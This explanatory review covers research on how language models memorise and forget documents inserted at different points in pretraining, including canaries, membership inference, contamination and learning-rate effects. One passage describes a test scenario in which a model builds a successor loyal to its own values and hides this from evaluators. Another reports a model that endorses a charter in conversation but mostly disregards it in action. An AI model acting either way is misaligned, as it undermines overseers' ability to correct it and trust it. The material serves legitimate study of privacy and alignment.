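# Forgetting and persistence of documents inserted at different points in language model pretraining

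## What does it mean to insert a document into pretraining, and how is its trace measured?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, developers run a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and scientific papers through the network and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the text better. Later, much shorter stages turn the model into an assistant.

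A language model trains on its corpus in a fixed order, and it may retain less of a document it saw in the first week than of one it saw in the last. Researchers test this by inserting their own texts at known points in the corpus and measuring how much of them the model retains. People who work on privacy and copyright hope that sensitive text fades. By contrast, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, add documents that describe a well-behaved AI and need the effect to last.

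### How a training run proceeds

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins the documents end to end into sequences of fixed length. A batch is a set of sequences that the model processes together. For each batch the training program computes how badly the model predicted the tokens (the loss), works out which small change to each parameter would reduce that loss (the gradient), and makes the change. That is one step. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write it in its simplest form:

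θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch at step t, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales each update to the parameters. After training on a document's batch, any information the model retains from the document is stored only in θ, and every later step changes θ again.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained for 1.1 million steps with batches of 19.9 million tokens, about 22 trillion tokens in all. A 1,000-token document makes up one part in 20,000 of such a batch and one part in 22 billion of the run.

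The learning rate starts near zero and climbs to its peak during a warm-up, which lasted 3,000 steps in that run. Schedules differ after that. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, let the rate fall along a cosine curve through pretraining and then lowered it linearly to zero. The K2 Team held the rate at its peak until pretraining ended and decayed it later. A document's position therefore determines how much training follows it and, on most schedules, how large a step the model took when it saw the document.

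Midtraining is the last part of base-model training, usually with a changed data mix and a falling learning rate. In the K2 run it covered another 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Teams differ on what it includes. The K2 Team count extending the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) as midtraining, whereas Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues' *Olmo 3* (2025) lists this extension as a separate stage after 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining.

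Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then use preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

Models train on most of their pretraining corpus only once, which Lesci and colleagues call standard for recent models. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two exceptions, each trained for four passes over the same 570 billion tokens, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating only the best data. Because a repeated document has several positions in training, experiments on forgetting start with texts that occur exactly once.

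### Placing a document in the run

Placement is the point in the training run where a document is inserted. Insertion is fiddly because it should disturb nothing else. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, a suite of models built to study memorisation, picked a training sequence at random and spliced the new text between two of its documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it. They then trimmed the sequence back to its original length without cutting the insertion. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, overwrote existing stretches of the data, so the number of tokens stayed the same. Both groups also searched the rest of the corpus for copies of their texts, because an extra copy would make the count of exposures (occurrences of a document in training) wrong.

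The texts come in two main kinds. A canary is a unique text whose only purpose is to make memorisation measurable. An invented example:

> The access phrase for locker 40 is copper, heron, ninety-one, lantern.

Those four words appear in that order nowhere else in the corpus, so if a model predicts them, it learned them from the canary.

A trait document describes or shows a disposition that the researchers hope the model will take on. Again invented:

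> The port's scheduling system noticed that its forecast had been wrong for two days. It told the duty officer at once, although it expected the engineers to take it offline as a result.

Trait documents, which describe how AI systems behave, are hard to compare with the insertions in *Hubble*. Plenty of ordinary text also discusses AI behavior, so a single trait document leaves no distinctive trace, and researchers therefore insert them in bulk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and other texts about AIs that behave well or badly. These texts accounted for up to about 1% of the training tokens, or roughly 5 billion tokens in a pretraining corpus of 500 billion. All the insertions in *Hubble*, including repeats, accounted for 0.08% of its smaller corpus.

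### Measuring what is left of a text

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the canary method in *The Secret Sharer* because they worried that a text-completion model trained on private messages might reveal someone's card number. The probability a model assigns to a text is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the text was in the training data. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of random words, even if only the random words were in its training data. The researchers therefore compared each canary's probability with the probabilities of other canaries they could have inserted but didn't.

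In one experiment they trained a small model on financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion versions of that sentence. Sort all of them from most to least probable under the trained model, and the position of the inserted one is its rank. The exposure score is then

exposure score = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of possible versions. The inserted number had rank 1, so its exposure score was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9. At rank 1,000 it would have scored 19.9. A canary in the middle of the list scores 1, which is what one expects of a number the model never trained on. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that somebody with access to the model would need.

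Once a canary ranks first, stronger memorisation cannot raise its score. The maximum score depends on the size of the list, so a four-digit secret can never score above 13.3. The score also requires a list of equally plausible alternatives, which a real article doesn't have.

For ordinary documents, researchers mostly use the log-likelihood gain. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the document, average over the tokens, and subtract the same average under a model that did not train on it:

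gain(d) = L_with(d) − L_without(d)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure during the midtraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model left an average trace of 0.0221 nats per token, after a correction explained below. That makes each token about 2% more probable, which multiplies to a factor of about four billion over 1,000 tokens. The effect is still smaller than the variation between documents that comes from other causes, since the standard deviation across their pairs of texts was 0.0309 nats per token.

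The gain can detect traces too small for any user to notice, but it can't show whether the model would write the text out or use its content. It also depends on the exact form of the text. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers converted from their LaTeX source and then scored the same papers converted from PDF, they estimated that only roughly a third of the effect carried over.

Verbatim extraction is a much less sensitive test. The researcher supplies the opening of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A match is strong evidence that the model memorized the text, provided the continuation is not one that any model would guess. A failure is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a text can leave a trace that extraction misses. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained, loss already showed a clear difference for Wikipedia passages inserted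 four times, while extraction showed one only from 16 copies. The nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion candidates, but simply letting the model continue "The random number is" would not have revealed it, because the most likely next digit was 0 and the canary begins with 2.

Asking a model questions about an inserted text tests whether it retained the content in a usable form. Wei and colleagues inserted short biographies and asked for a person's university, birthday or email address. After 16 exposures, their 8-billion-parameter model picked the right detail almost every time when the prompt contained nearly all of the rest of the biography, but accuracy was considerably lower when the prompt gave only the name. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, more copies in training could mean lower accuracy when items were inserted as multiple-choice questions and then tested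 as fill-in-the-blank sentences. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the question format, and a right one may be a guess or come from other documents.

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a given text, usually by checking whether its loss on that text falls below a threshold. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. They also report the share of training texts the test identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts. For passages from little-read books that appeared once in 500 billion tokens, the best method Wei and colleagues tried reached an AUC of 0.545. Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 with a nearly ideal comparison model, but identified only 3.8% of the documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Poor detection of single documents doesn't prove that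 the trace has gone, since 13 matched pairs of documents were enough to show, with 80% statistical power, that training on the group had left one.

Whether a model appears to have forgotten a canary also depends partly on the choice of canary. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on canaries made of an ordinary opening and a short secret. Choosing secrets that were unlikely in that context raised the share of canaries detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from 4.2% to 49.6%.

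Researchers need behavioural tests to tell whether a model has picked up a trait, because the measures above don't show this. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's present values while hiding this from evaluators. They asked every question in eight formats, because the order and labelling of options affect models' answers. They also gave the models a personality questionnaire. The team wrote no documents for 1,503 of the scenarios, so a change in the models' answers to those could not come from training on the same situation.

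Such a test records which option a model picks, but a model that picks the right option can still act against it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then made two versions with slightly different fine-tuning. In conversation, both versions knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often. When they had to choose ships and the charter conflicted with profit, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

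### What to compare with

Every one of these measures needs a control, because models get better at predicting nearly everything as training goes on. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the average log-likelihood of a document rises from −2.90 just before the model trains on it to −2.70 at a later checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. If similar documents outside the training data went from −2.92 to −2.75 over the same period, then 0.17 of the document's 0.20 gain would have happened anyway, and only 0.03 is due to training on it. Lesci and colleagues use this calculation, which econometricians call difference-in-differences. It assumes that the document and the comparison documents would have improved at the same pace if the model had not trained on the document.

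The held-out texts in that example are one kind of control. They work best when each is matched to an inserted text in source, length and difficulty, and the one to insert is chosen at random from each pair. The other kind is a second model trained on the same data in the same order, but without the insertions.

A twin would be a nearly perfect comparison for a single inserted document. In practice, researchers insert thousands of documents at once to save money, and training on some of them also improves the model's predictions of others on the same subject. Banaei and colleagues could measure this effect because they had both a twin and partners. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on were 0.0421 nats per token more probable under the model with the insertions, because it had trained on other papers. The effect of training on a particular paper was 0.0232 nats per token. With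 the twin alone, they would have mistaken general familiarity with scientific papers for memory of individual ones.

The purpose of trait documents is to produce that spillover, and they have no partner text to subtract, so the control has to be another model. Baines and colleagues trained their control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference in behaviour.

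### Two ways to plot forgetting

Lesci and colleagues arrange their estimates in a grid. Each row represents the documents from one training step, each column represents a checkpoint, and each cell gives the effect of those documents on the model at that checkpoint. Readers can see forgetting by looking along a row or down a column.

Each row shows the effect of the same documents over time. The effect is zero until the model trains on them, then jumps, and afterwards shrinks or holds. Retention is the share of the initial effect that remains, calculated by dividing each later value by the first one measured after the model trains on the documents. Plotting retention against the amount of training since then gives the forgetting curve. Because developers save checkpoints only occasionally, the first measurement comes some steps late. Part of the effect may already have faded by then, which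 would make retention look higher than it was.

Down the last column, one compares documents of different placement in the finished model. This is cheaper, since it needs no intermediate checkpoints, and it answers the practical question of what the final model still contains. Wei and colleagues did a version of it with six separate models, each with its insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training. Most comparisons of trait documents have to work this way too, because a model early in its run can't yet handle the questions. (Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining partly so that their models would know the format.)

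But the last column doesn't show how large each document's trace was at the start. An early document may have left a large trace that mostly faded, and a late one a small trace that lasted, and the two would look the same at the end. Banaei and colleagues found a nearly flat last column in a run where the values fell steeply along the rows.

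## Is text seen early in training forgotten by the end?

The effect of an inserted text on a model shrinks during later training, but researchers have disagreed about whether any effect remains at the end. Two groups reached different conclusions in 2022, and a 2025 experiment suggests that much of the disagreement came from what their models trained on after the insertion.

### Two studies from 2022

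In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models of several sizes on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. That is very little text for a language model, so the models went through it dozens of times. At a chosen point, the researchers trained the model once on a "special batch", the whole validation set (articles normally kept out of training for testing). They then went back to the usual articles and tracked the share of tokens in the special batch for which the model's top guess was correct.

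In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this share fell more and more slowly, changing by around 0.01 per pass over the first three passes through the articles and by 0.001 or less per pass over the last three. The researchers called the lowest value the forgetting baseline. It was higher in larger models, and in a 125-million-parameter model it hardly depended on whether the special batch came in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass. Taken at face value, these results mean that models permanently retain part of a text, that larger models retain more of it, and that its position in training makes no difference.

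There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. The baseline is a raw share of correct guesses, with nothing subtracted for what the model would have guessed anyway. Any decent model predicts many tokens of an unfamiliar Wikipedia article correctly, and a larger one predicts more of them, so some of the rise with model size may have nothing to do with memory. Also, the special batch's perplexity, which goes up as a model gives a text lower probability, was still climbing after the share of correct guesses had levelled off. The model was becoming less certain of tokens that it still ranked first. (Some of that climb may be a side effect of going over the same articles so many times, which tends to make a model worse at predicting other text.)

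*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) studies forgetting in the context of privacy. It defines an example as forgotten if, some number of steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. For membership inference, that rate could be 50%, the same as random guessing. An example can therefore count as forgotten under one attack but not under a more effective one.

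Their language model had 110 million parameters and made a single pass, 83,216 steps long, over C4, a large corpus of web text. The canaries were strings of random tokens. Each insertion filled one batch with 256 different canaries, some appearing once and others up to 100 times. The researchers inserted these batches 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through the run. The canaries' exposure scores rose to 2 and fell back to 1, the level of guessing, within 10,000 steps. Canaries inserted at 10% and at 50% behaved similarly.

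A score of 2 only means that a canary ranks at the edge of the top quarter of the list, so this model had memorized little that it could forget. A speech recognition model in the same study had memorized more. It trained repeatedly on recordings that included canary sentences, each inserted up to 20 times, until the researchers removed the canaries at step 50,000. Over the next 10,000 steps, the exposure score of the canaries inserted 20 times fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which means they became about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps the score was roughly 2, still slightly above the level expected from guessing.

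Accuracy can make forgetting look more complete than it is, a caveat that applies to the benchmark experiments below. In an experiment with an image classifier, researchers inserted hard-to-classify pictures into training ten times each. About 20,000 steps later, the model's accuracy on them had stopped falling, which would normally suggest that forgetting was over. But when a membership inference attack picked out pictures as training data, it was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

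### Can a trace last forever?

More training doesn't guarantee forgetting. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with an example that uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre and then moving each centre to the middle of its group.

They used points on a line in three clumps, around −1, 0.03 and 1, and allowed the algorithm only two groups. The middle clump therefore has to join one of its neighbours, and it is slightly closer to the right one. The first data to arrive are ten points from each outer clump, followed by one stray point at −0.01. The stray point is slightly closer to the left centre, so it joins the left group and moves that centre from −1 to about −0.91. When a hundred new points from each clump then arrive, the middle clump is about 0.94 from the left centre and 0.97 from the right, so it joins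 the left group. Without the stray point, it would have joined the right one.

The stray point is now one among hundreds, but over 200 trials, an attacker could still tell from the final grouping, with 97% accuracy, whether the point had been in the data. The researchers designed this case so that forgetting would fail, and they didn't find anything like it in the neural networks they tested. But it shows that an early example can push a learning algorithm towards a particular solution, and that later data may not reverse the effect.

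The researchers think ordinary models forget because of nondeterminism, meaning randomness in training that an outsider doesn't know about. Someone who knows every other training example and the exact order can test whether one particular example was included by running the training with and without it and seeing which result matches. The researchers tried this attack on a simple classifier of clothing images. It was 97% accurate on examples from the fifth pass, even after 95 passes, and they attributed the missing 3% to small random variations in the computer's arithmetic.

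A toy problem shows what is going on. Suppose the model is just a running estimate θ of an average, and each training step moves it towards the next example x:

θₙₑw = θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

If two runs differ only in one early example, every later step multiplies the gap between their estimates by (1 − 2η). With η = 0.05, the gap shrinks by 10% per step and is about 0.003% of its original size after 100 steps. It never reaches exactly zero, so someone who knows all the later examples can always tell the two runs apart.

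Somebody who doesn't know the later examples has a much harder time, because the estimate also moves around depending on which examples happened to come up, and this random movement soon dwarfs the gap. Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on how different the two possible sets of outcomes can be. Let one run train on an example v and the other on its opposite, −v, and let both then take k steps on random examples from a normal distribution with covariance Σ. Then

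Dₐ ≤ (2a / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Dₐ is the Rényi divergence of order a, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit falls as k grows. It is higher when v is unusual compared with the other data, which fits what they saw in practice, since their image models forgot hard examples more slowly than easy ones.

In these experiments, "forgotten" means that a particular test no longer detects a trace of the text. Comparing the model with a twin model can reveal traces that an outside attacker would miss.

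### Fresh text and recycled text

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) asked whether benchmark questions that leak into training data make a finished model look better than it is. The answer depends on how long training continues after the model sees those questions, which they measured in Chinchilla multiples. One multiple, named after a 2022 model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. Their main model had 124 million parameters, so one multiple was about 2.5 billion tokens, and they trained it for 15 multiples.

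The researchers took questions from seven benchmarks and inserted them at random positions between the first and second multiple, repeating each one 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training data as a control. They had first removed near-copies of the same question, which are common in benchmarks and would have spoiled the comparison.

At the end of the second multiple, the model predicted the inserted questions far better than the control questions. One multiple later, the gap in loss had narrowed a lot, but all four groups of inserted questions still had higher accuracy than the control. After five multiples of clean text, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for the questions that the model had trained on 144 times. For comparison, a model of the same size that trained for one multiple, with the questions scattered throughout, correctly answered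 96% of the questions it had seen 144 times and 42% of the control questions.

This appears to contradict the floor that Tirumala and colleagues found. Bordt and colleagues suspected that the later training text explained the difference, because earlier studies that found a floor had mostly trained models on the same data many times. To test this, they repeated their experiment but replaced the new text after the second multiple with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, a corpus almost exactly the size of WikiText-103. The gap in loss between inserted and control questions narrowed as before, but levelled off above zero.

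Bordt and colleagues conclude that new data is important for forgetting, but don't say exactly why. A plausible reason is that a model soon predicts recycled text well, so the loss and gradients are small and the parameters change little. Fresh text keeps producing errors, and each correction can overwrite some of what the model learned from an earlier document, an effect known as interference. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They broke down how the loss on memorised sequences changed during the training of the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data and order. For sequences with many copies in the corpus, they traced forgetting to a mismatch between the updates that support the sequence and the updates from other text.

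Recycling probably doesn't fully explain the 2022 floor, because that experiment also ran without weight decay, the small shrinking of all parameters at every step. When Bordt and colleagues switched weight decay off in theirs, the model still forgot a great deal on fresh text, but more slowly, and a statistically significant difference in accuracy remained after the same five multiples. Their "complete" forgetting therefore holds for a particular training recipe. It also refers to accuracy, which can stop changing while a more sensitive test still detects an effect, as the image experiment showed.

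They then tried larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which are earlier members of the OLMo family. Starting from checkpoints of these models, they inserted the questions from four benchmarks four times each and continued normal pretraining. This time the control was the accuracy of the original, clean models.

The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or 13% of its remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. On two of the benchmarks, the difference from the clean model was no longer significant, and on the other two about 2 points remained. The smaller model gained 15 points and lost 96% of that gain in 1% of its remaining training.

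The two curves nearly coincide when the smaller model's curve is stretched by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the models' parameter counts, so the larger model needed about six times as much text to forget the same share. This agrees with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models retain text for longer, but gives no sign that they retain it permanently. The 7B experiment took six weeks on four high-end processors and covered only a small part of the model's remaining training, so nobody knows whether the last 2 points would have disappeared too.

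### Inserting texts in one part of the run

In their forgetting experiments, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions after the models had already trained for a while. They cite earlier evidence that models more quickly forget what they learn very early, before they have useful internal representations of language, and say that their experiments don't cover this case.

*Hubble* examines whether text seen early in training is forgotten by the end. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters each on 100 billion tokens, confining the inserted documents to one quarter or one half of training. They compared these with a model that had the insertions spread over the whole run and one that had no insertions.

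The model given the texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memorisation of them at the end. The model given them in the last quarter memorised more than the one given them at even intervals, and also reproduced more of them. The number of copies was the same, so placement had a strong effect. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers who have to train on sensitive data should put it early to protect privacy.

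The final results alone can't show whether the models simply learned less from each early copy because they were still poor at predicting language then, but the intermediate checkpoints can. Every 2,000 steps, Wei and colleagues tested the models on texts that they had inserted 256 times. They measured the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages, and they checked whether the models gave a sentence from the training data a higher probability than a sentence with the same meaning that had not been in the data.

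Both measures rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked when it had seen them all, and then declined. So the model with early insertions did learn the texts and later forgot them. In that model's training data, a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 47 steps during the first 12,000 steps and not at all in the remaining 36,000.

Those 36,000 steps contain 75 billion tokens, or a little over three Chinchilla multiples for a model of this size. That fits reasonably well with the smaller model of Bordt and colleagues, where the effect was still clear after one multiple and gone after five. The agreement is encouraging given the different models and texts, but it is only rough, because the number of copies and the tests also differed and Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each window.

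The learning rate also differed between the windows. It rose during the first 5% of the run and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so texts in the last quarter produced smaller updates than most earlier ones. The model still remembered these late texts best, so having no further training after them evidently mattered more than the smaller updates, at least on this schedule and with this many copies.

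### Results that point the other way

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, looked for an effect of order before *Hubble* did, using naturally occurring texts. The researchers gave each model the opening of every sequence in its training data, in the original order, and counted how many it continued correctly. If models remembered late text better, these counts should rise towards the end of the run. Instead, they very closely followed a Poisson distribution, as expected when events happen at a constant average rate. The researchers were surprised, and concluded that order has little influence on memorisation.

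Lesci and colleagues studied the same family of models and found that the position of a text and the learning rate at that point both mattered considerably, and that larger models retained text for longer. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lesci and colleagues measured small changes in log-likelihood, averaged over many texts, while the earlier test counted only word-for-word recall. Models recall mainly texts that occur many times in the corpus, usually with copies scattered over the whole run. A repeated licence notice, for example, has no single position in training, so a test that mostly detects such texts will tend to miss an effect of placement.

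*Apertus* (2025) reports a result that fits less well with the idea that early text is forgotten. It describes two much larger open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers inserted one set of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, into the first 9 trillion tokens and another set into the next 3 trillion. Among the most strongly memorised passages, the models reproduced more of the early set, in some comparisons by as much as 50 tokens in a continuation of 500. The developers call this a potential primacy effect.

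The comparison of early and late text is weak evidence, as the developers acknowledge. The two sets contained different passages, and the later ones may have been harder to memorise. The developers also trained both models with a loss that skips some tokens of each text to prevent verbatim recall. This mostly worked, and even passages with 128 copies were, on average, no easier to extract than passages that had never been in the data. The comparison covered only the 5% of passages recalled most strongly, and the very strongest came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear all over the web. A Bible passage in the "early" set was therefore probably in the later data as well. Still, no other experiment has compared early and late insertions at this scale, and the results don't support the idea that early text is forgotten faster.

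### How far the results reach

The clearest results come from models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, and the only ones with insertions confined to the first part of a run come from models with 1 billion or fewer. Applying them to today's models requires a lot of extrapolation. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or more than 150 Chinchilla multiples. If five multiples are enough to erase a set of test questions, a handful of documents from the first quarter of that run should have left no measurable trace of their wording. That inference would not apply to a very large model trained for only a few multiples. Nobody has tested either case with controlled insertions.

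The evidence is also limited to certain kinds of text. Bordt and colleagues tested models only on exact copies of the questions they had inserted, and they warn that models may forget random strings or personal details at a different rate. The biographies in *Hubble* partly fill that gap, but there too the researchers tested for specific details that the model could reproduce. A model could fail all of these tests and still have learned something more general from the document, such as a writing style or an assumption about how AI systems behave.

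Most of these experiments also repeated the inserted text, because a single copy often has too small an effect to measure. Bordt and colleagues left out single copies because one copy changed accuracy by only a point or two in their early trials. Log-likelihood is sensitive enough to track single copies. In the midtraining run of Banaei and colleagues, the earliest documents still had about a fifth of their peak effect at the end, but they were as easy to detect in the finished model as documents inserted much later.

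## Why can early and late documents look equally well remembered in the finished model?

How much a finished model retains of a document depends on how strongly it learned the document and how much it then forgot. If the learning rate falls during training, early documents have a larger initial effect than late ones, but the model then loses more of that effect. In the OLMo 2 experiment of Banaei and colleagues, these two differences almost exactly cancelled, so early and late documents had about the same effect on the finished model, even though it had forgotten most of what it learned from the early ones.

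### A second copy of an official run

The Allen Institute for AI trained its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in midtraining. It released the checkpoint from before midtraining, along with the training code and the random seed that fixes the order of the midtraining data. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat midtraining with the same text in the same order, apart from the documents they inserted, and use the institute's own model as the control. Midtraining has 23,852 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, and the learning rate falls linearly from its peak at the first step to zero.

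The researchers grouped candidate documents by source and length, sorted each group by how hard the model found the text before midtraining, and paired neighbours. A coin flip decided which document of each pair to insert. This gave 7,814 pairs, and the inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, with each inserted document appearing once. (The team also inserted some papers up to 32 times, and put both models through post-training, which left most of the average effect in place.)

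For each pair, the effect of insertion is the difference between two gains:

effect = [L_treated(in) − L_control(in)] − [L_treated(out) − L_control(out)]

L is the average log-likelihood per token, "in" refers to the inserted document, and "out" refers to its partner. The second bracket removes the spillover between similar documents.

The average effect in the finished model was 0.0221 nats per token, as given earlier, which made each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers got the same average when they replaced the control with another official run that used the same data in a different order.

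### Flat at the end, steep along the way

Banaei and colleagues found that a document's position in training hardly changed its effect on the finished model. Over the first 90% of the run, inserting a document 1,000 steps later raised its final effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model forgot nothing, even over 45 billion tokens of further training.

The intermediate checkpoints contradict that. Both runs saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers could follow the same documents through training. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the average effect was within 0.0011 nats of zero for every group of documents. It jumped after insertion and then shrank. This decline can't be due to the control model catching up, because both models trained on the same text from then on, apart from the other insertions.

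| | Inserted before step 4,000 | Inserted after step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at first measurement (nats per token) | 0.0843 | 0.0217 |
| Share left at the end | 21% | 82% |
| Effect at the end (nats per token) | 0.0177 | 0.0178 |

The early documents had almost four times the initial effect of the late ones, but the share of that effect that remained was about a quarter as large. The remaining effect, which is the product of the first two rows, is therefore nearly the same in both columns.

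With all placements combined, retention was 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 steps (roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens), 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 steps (8 to 13 billion), and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 steps (25 to 34 billion). The earliest documents still had 21% of their effect after about 20,000 steps or more, so their retention was no lower than the 19% measured after 12,000 to 16,000 steps. The two figures cover different sets of documents, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the model forgot very little towards the end of training, when the learning rate was close to zero.

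The final effect is only roughly flat across insertion points. If the first and last groups both ended at about 0.018 and the average over all documents was 0.0221, the groups in between must have ended higher, at around 0.024 if the insertions were evenly spread. The final effect therefore rises a little with later placement and drops again near the end, but this variation is small compared with the fourfold difference at first measurement.

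### Why a falling learning rate has this effect

A document seen at a high learning rate changes the parameters a lot, but so do the documents that come soon after it, and they overwrite part of what the model learned from it. Late in the run, each document changes the parameters only slightly, but the documents after it do little to undo that change. Lesci and colleagues had already proposed this explanation for the Pythia models, where the immediate effect of a text rose and fell with the learning rate.

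The running average from the previous section, in which each new example arrives with a weight of 2η, shows how the cancellation can be exact. If 2η is 1/t at step t, the estimate is the ordinary average of all examples so far. The tenth example makes up 1/10 of it on arrival, and the fiftieth makes up 1/50. After 100 steps, each makes up 1/100, so you can't tell from the final average which came first, even though the tenth has kept 10% of its initial weight and the fiftieth 50%. With a constant learning rate, every example would start with the same weight, so later ones would have more left at the end.

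OLMo 2's learning rate fell in a straight line. Setting 2η to a(1 − t/T) in the same toy problem, where a is the starting value and T is the number of steps, gives an example from step t the final weight

w(t) ≈ a(1 − t/T) · exp(−aT(1 − t/T)²/2)

The part before the dot is the initial effect, and the exponential is the share of it that survives. As t approaches T, the initial effect shrinks and the surviving share grows. If the run is long enough, the final weight is low for the first examples, rises for later ones, and then falls to zero for the last ones because the model barely learns from them. The OLMo 2 results appear to have a much flatter version of this shape.

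Under the published schedule, the average learning rate was about eleven times higher for the early group in the table than for the late group, but the first measured effect was only four times larger, so the model did not behave like a running average. The cancellation was therefore a coincidence in this run, and there is no reason to expect it in general.

### How far to trust the curves

Banaei and colleagues took their first measurement an average of 495 steps after insertion, so every retention figure is an upper bound. The error is probably largest for early documents, which faded fastest.

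A document's placement determined the learning rate used for it and its position in the data mix, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The learning rate is the more likely cause, because the training program had shuffled the whole midtraining dataset, which should have kept the mix similar throughout. The researchers added the checkpoint analysis after fixing their original plan. They studied only one model in one stage, so "early" means early in midtraining, when the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

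*Octen-WebGR* (2026) tests the effect of the learning rate more directly. It describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to return the right web address for a search query. Its developers ran two versions of the same training from one checkpoint, with the same examples in the same order but different learning rates. They then looked at examples that appeared only once, fairly early in the final stretch of training. The learning rates after that point added up to nearly the same total in both versions, so forgetting should have been about equal. But when the model saw these examples, the learning rate was 79% of its peak in one version and 35% in the other. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first version and 0.3 in the second.

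Over the whole final stretch, though, the two versions ranked the right address first for nearly the same share of comparable examples, 77.4% and 77.3%. The version with the higher early learning rate also had a very low rate at the end, when it learned almost nothing from examples. Nearly equal final scores again came from quite different learning during training.

### Other schedules give other results

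If the flat result depends on the schedule, it should disappear when the schedule changes. The same search model provides some evidence of this. In its third round of training, the learning rate stayed at its peak until the last 27.5% of the data. The finished model ranked the right address first for 45.3% of the examples seen during that last part and 30.0% of those seen earlier. In the fourth round, the rate fell over the last 74% of the data, and the difference disappeared. The third-round advantage is uncertain, though, because it shrank to 1.8 points, within the noise, when the developers sampled examples in proportion to how often people clicked on them.

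Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the loss of finished models on each batch of the models' training data, in the original order. All batches came from the same random mix, so equal retention would give a flat curve. The curves instead had a valley, because the models predicted text from one part of training best. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum 70% of the way through training, the valley came before the drop. When it fell linearly to zero, the valley came shortly before the end, and the loss rose again for the last batches.

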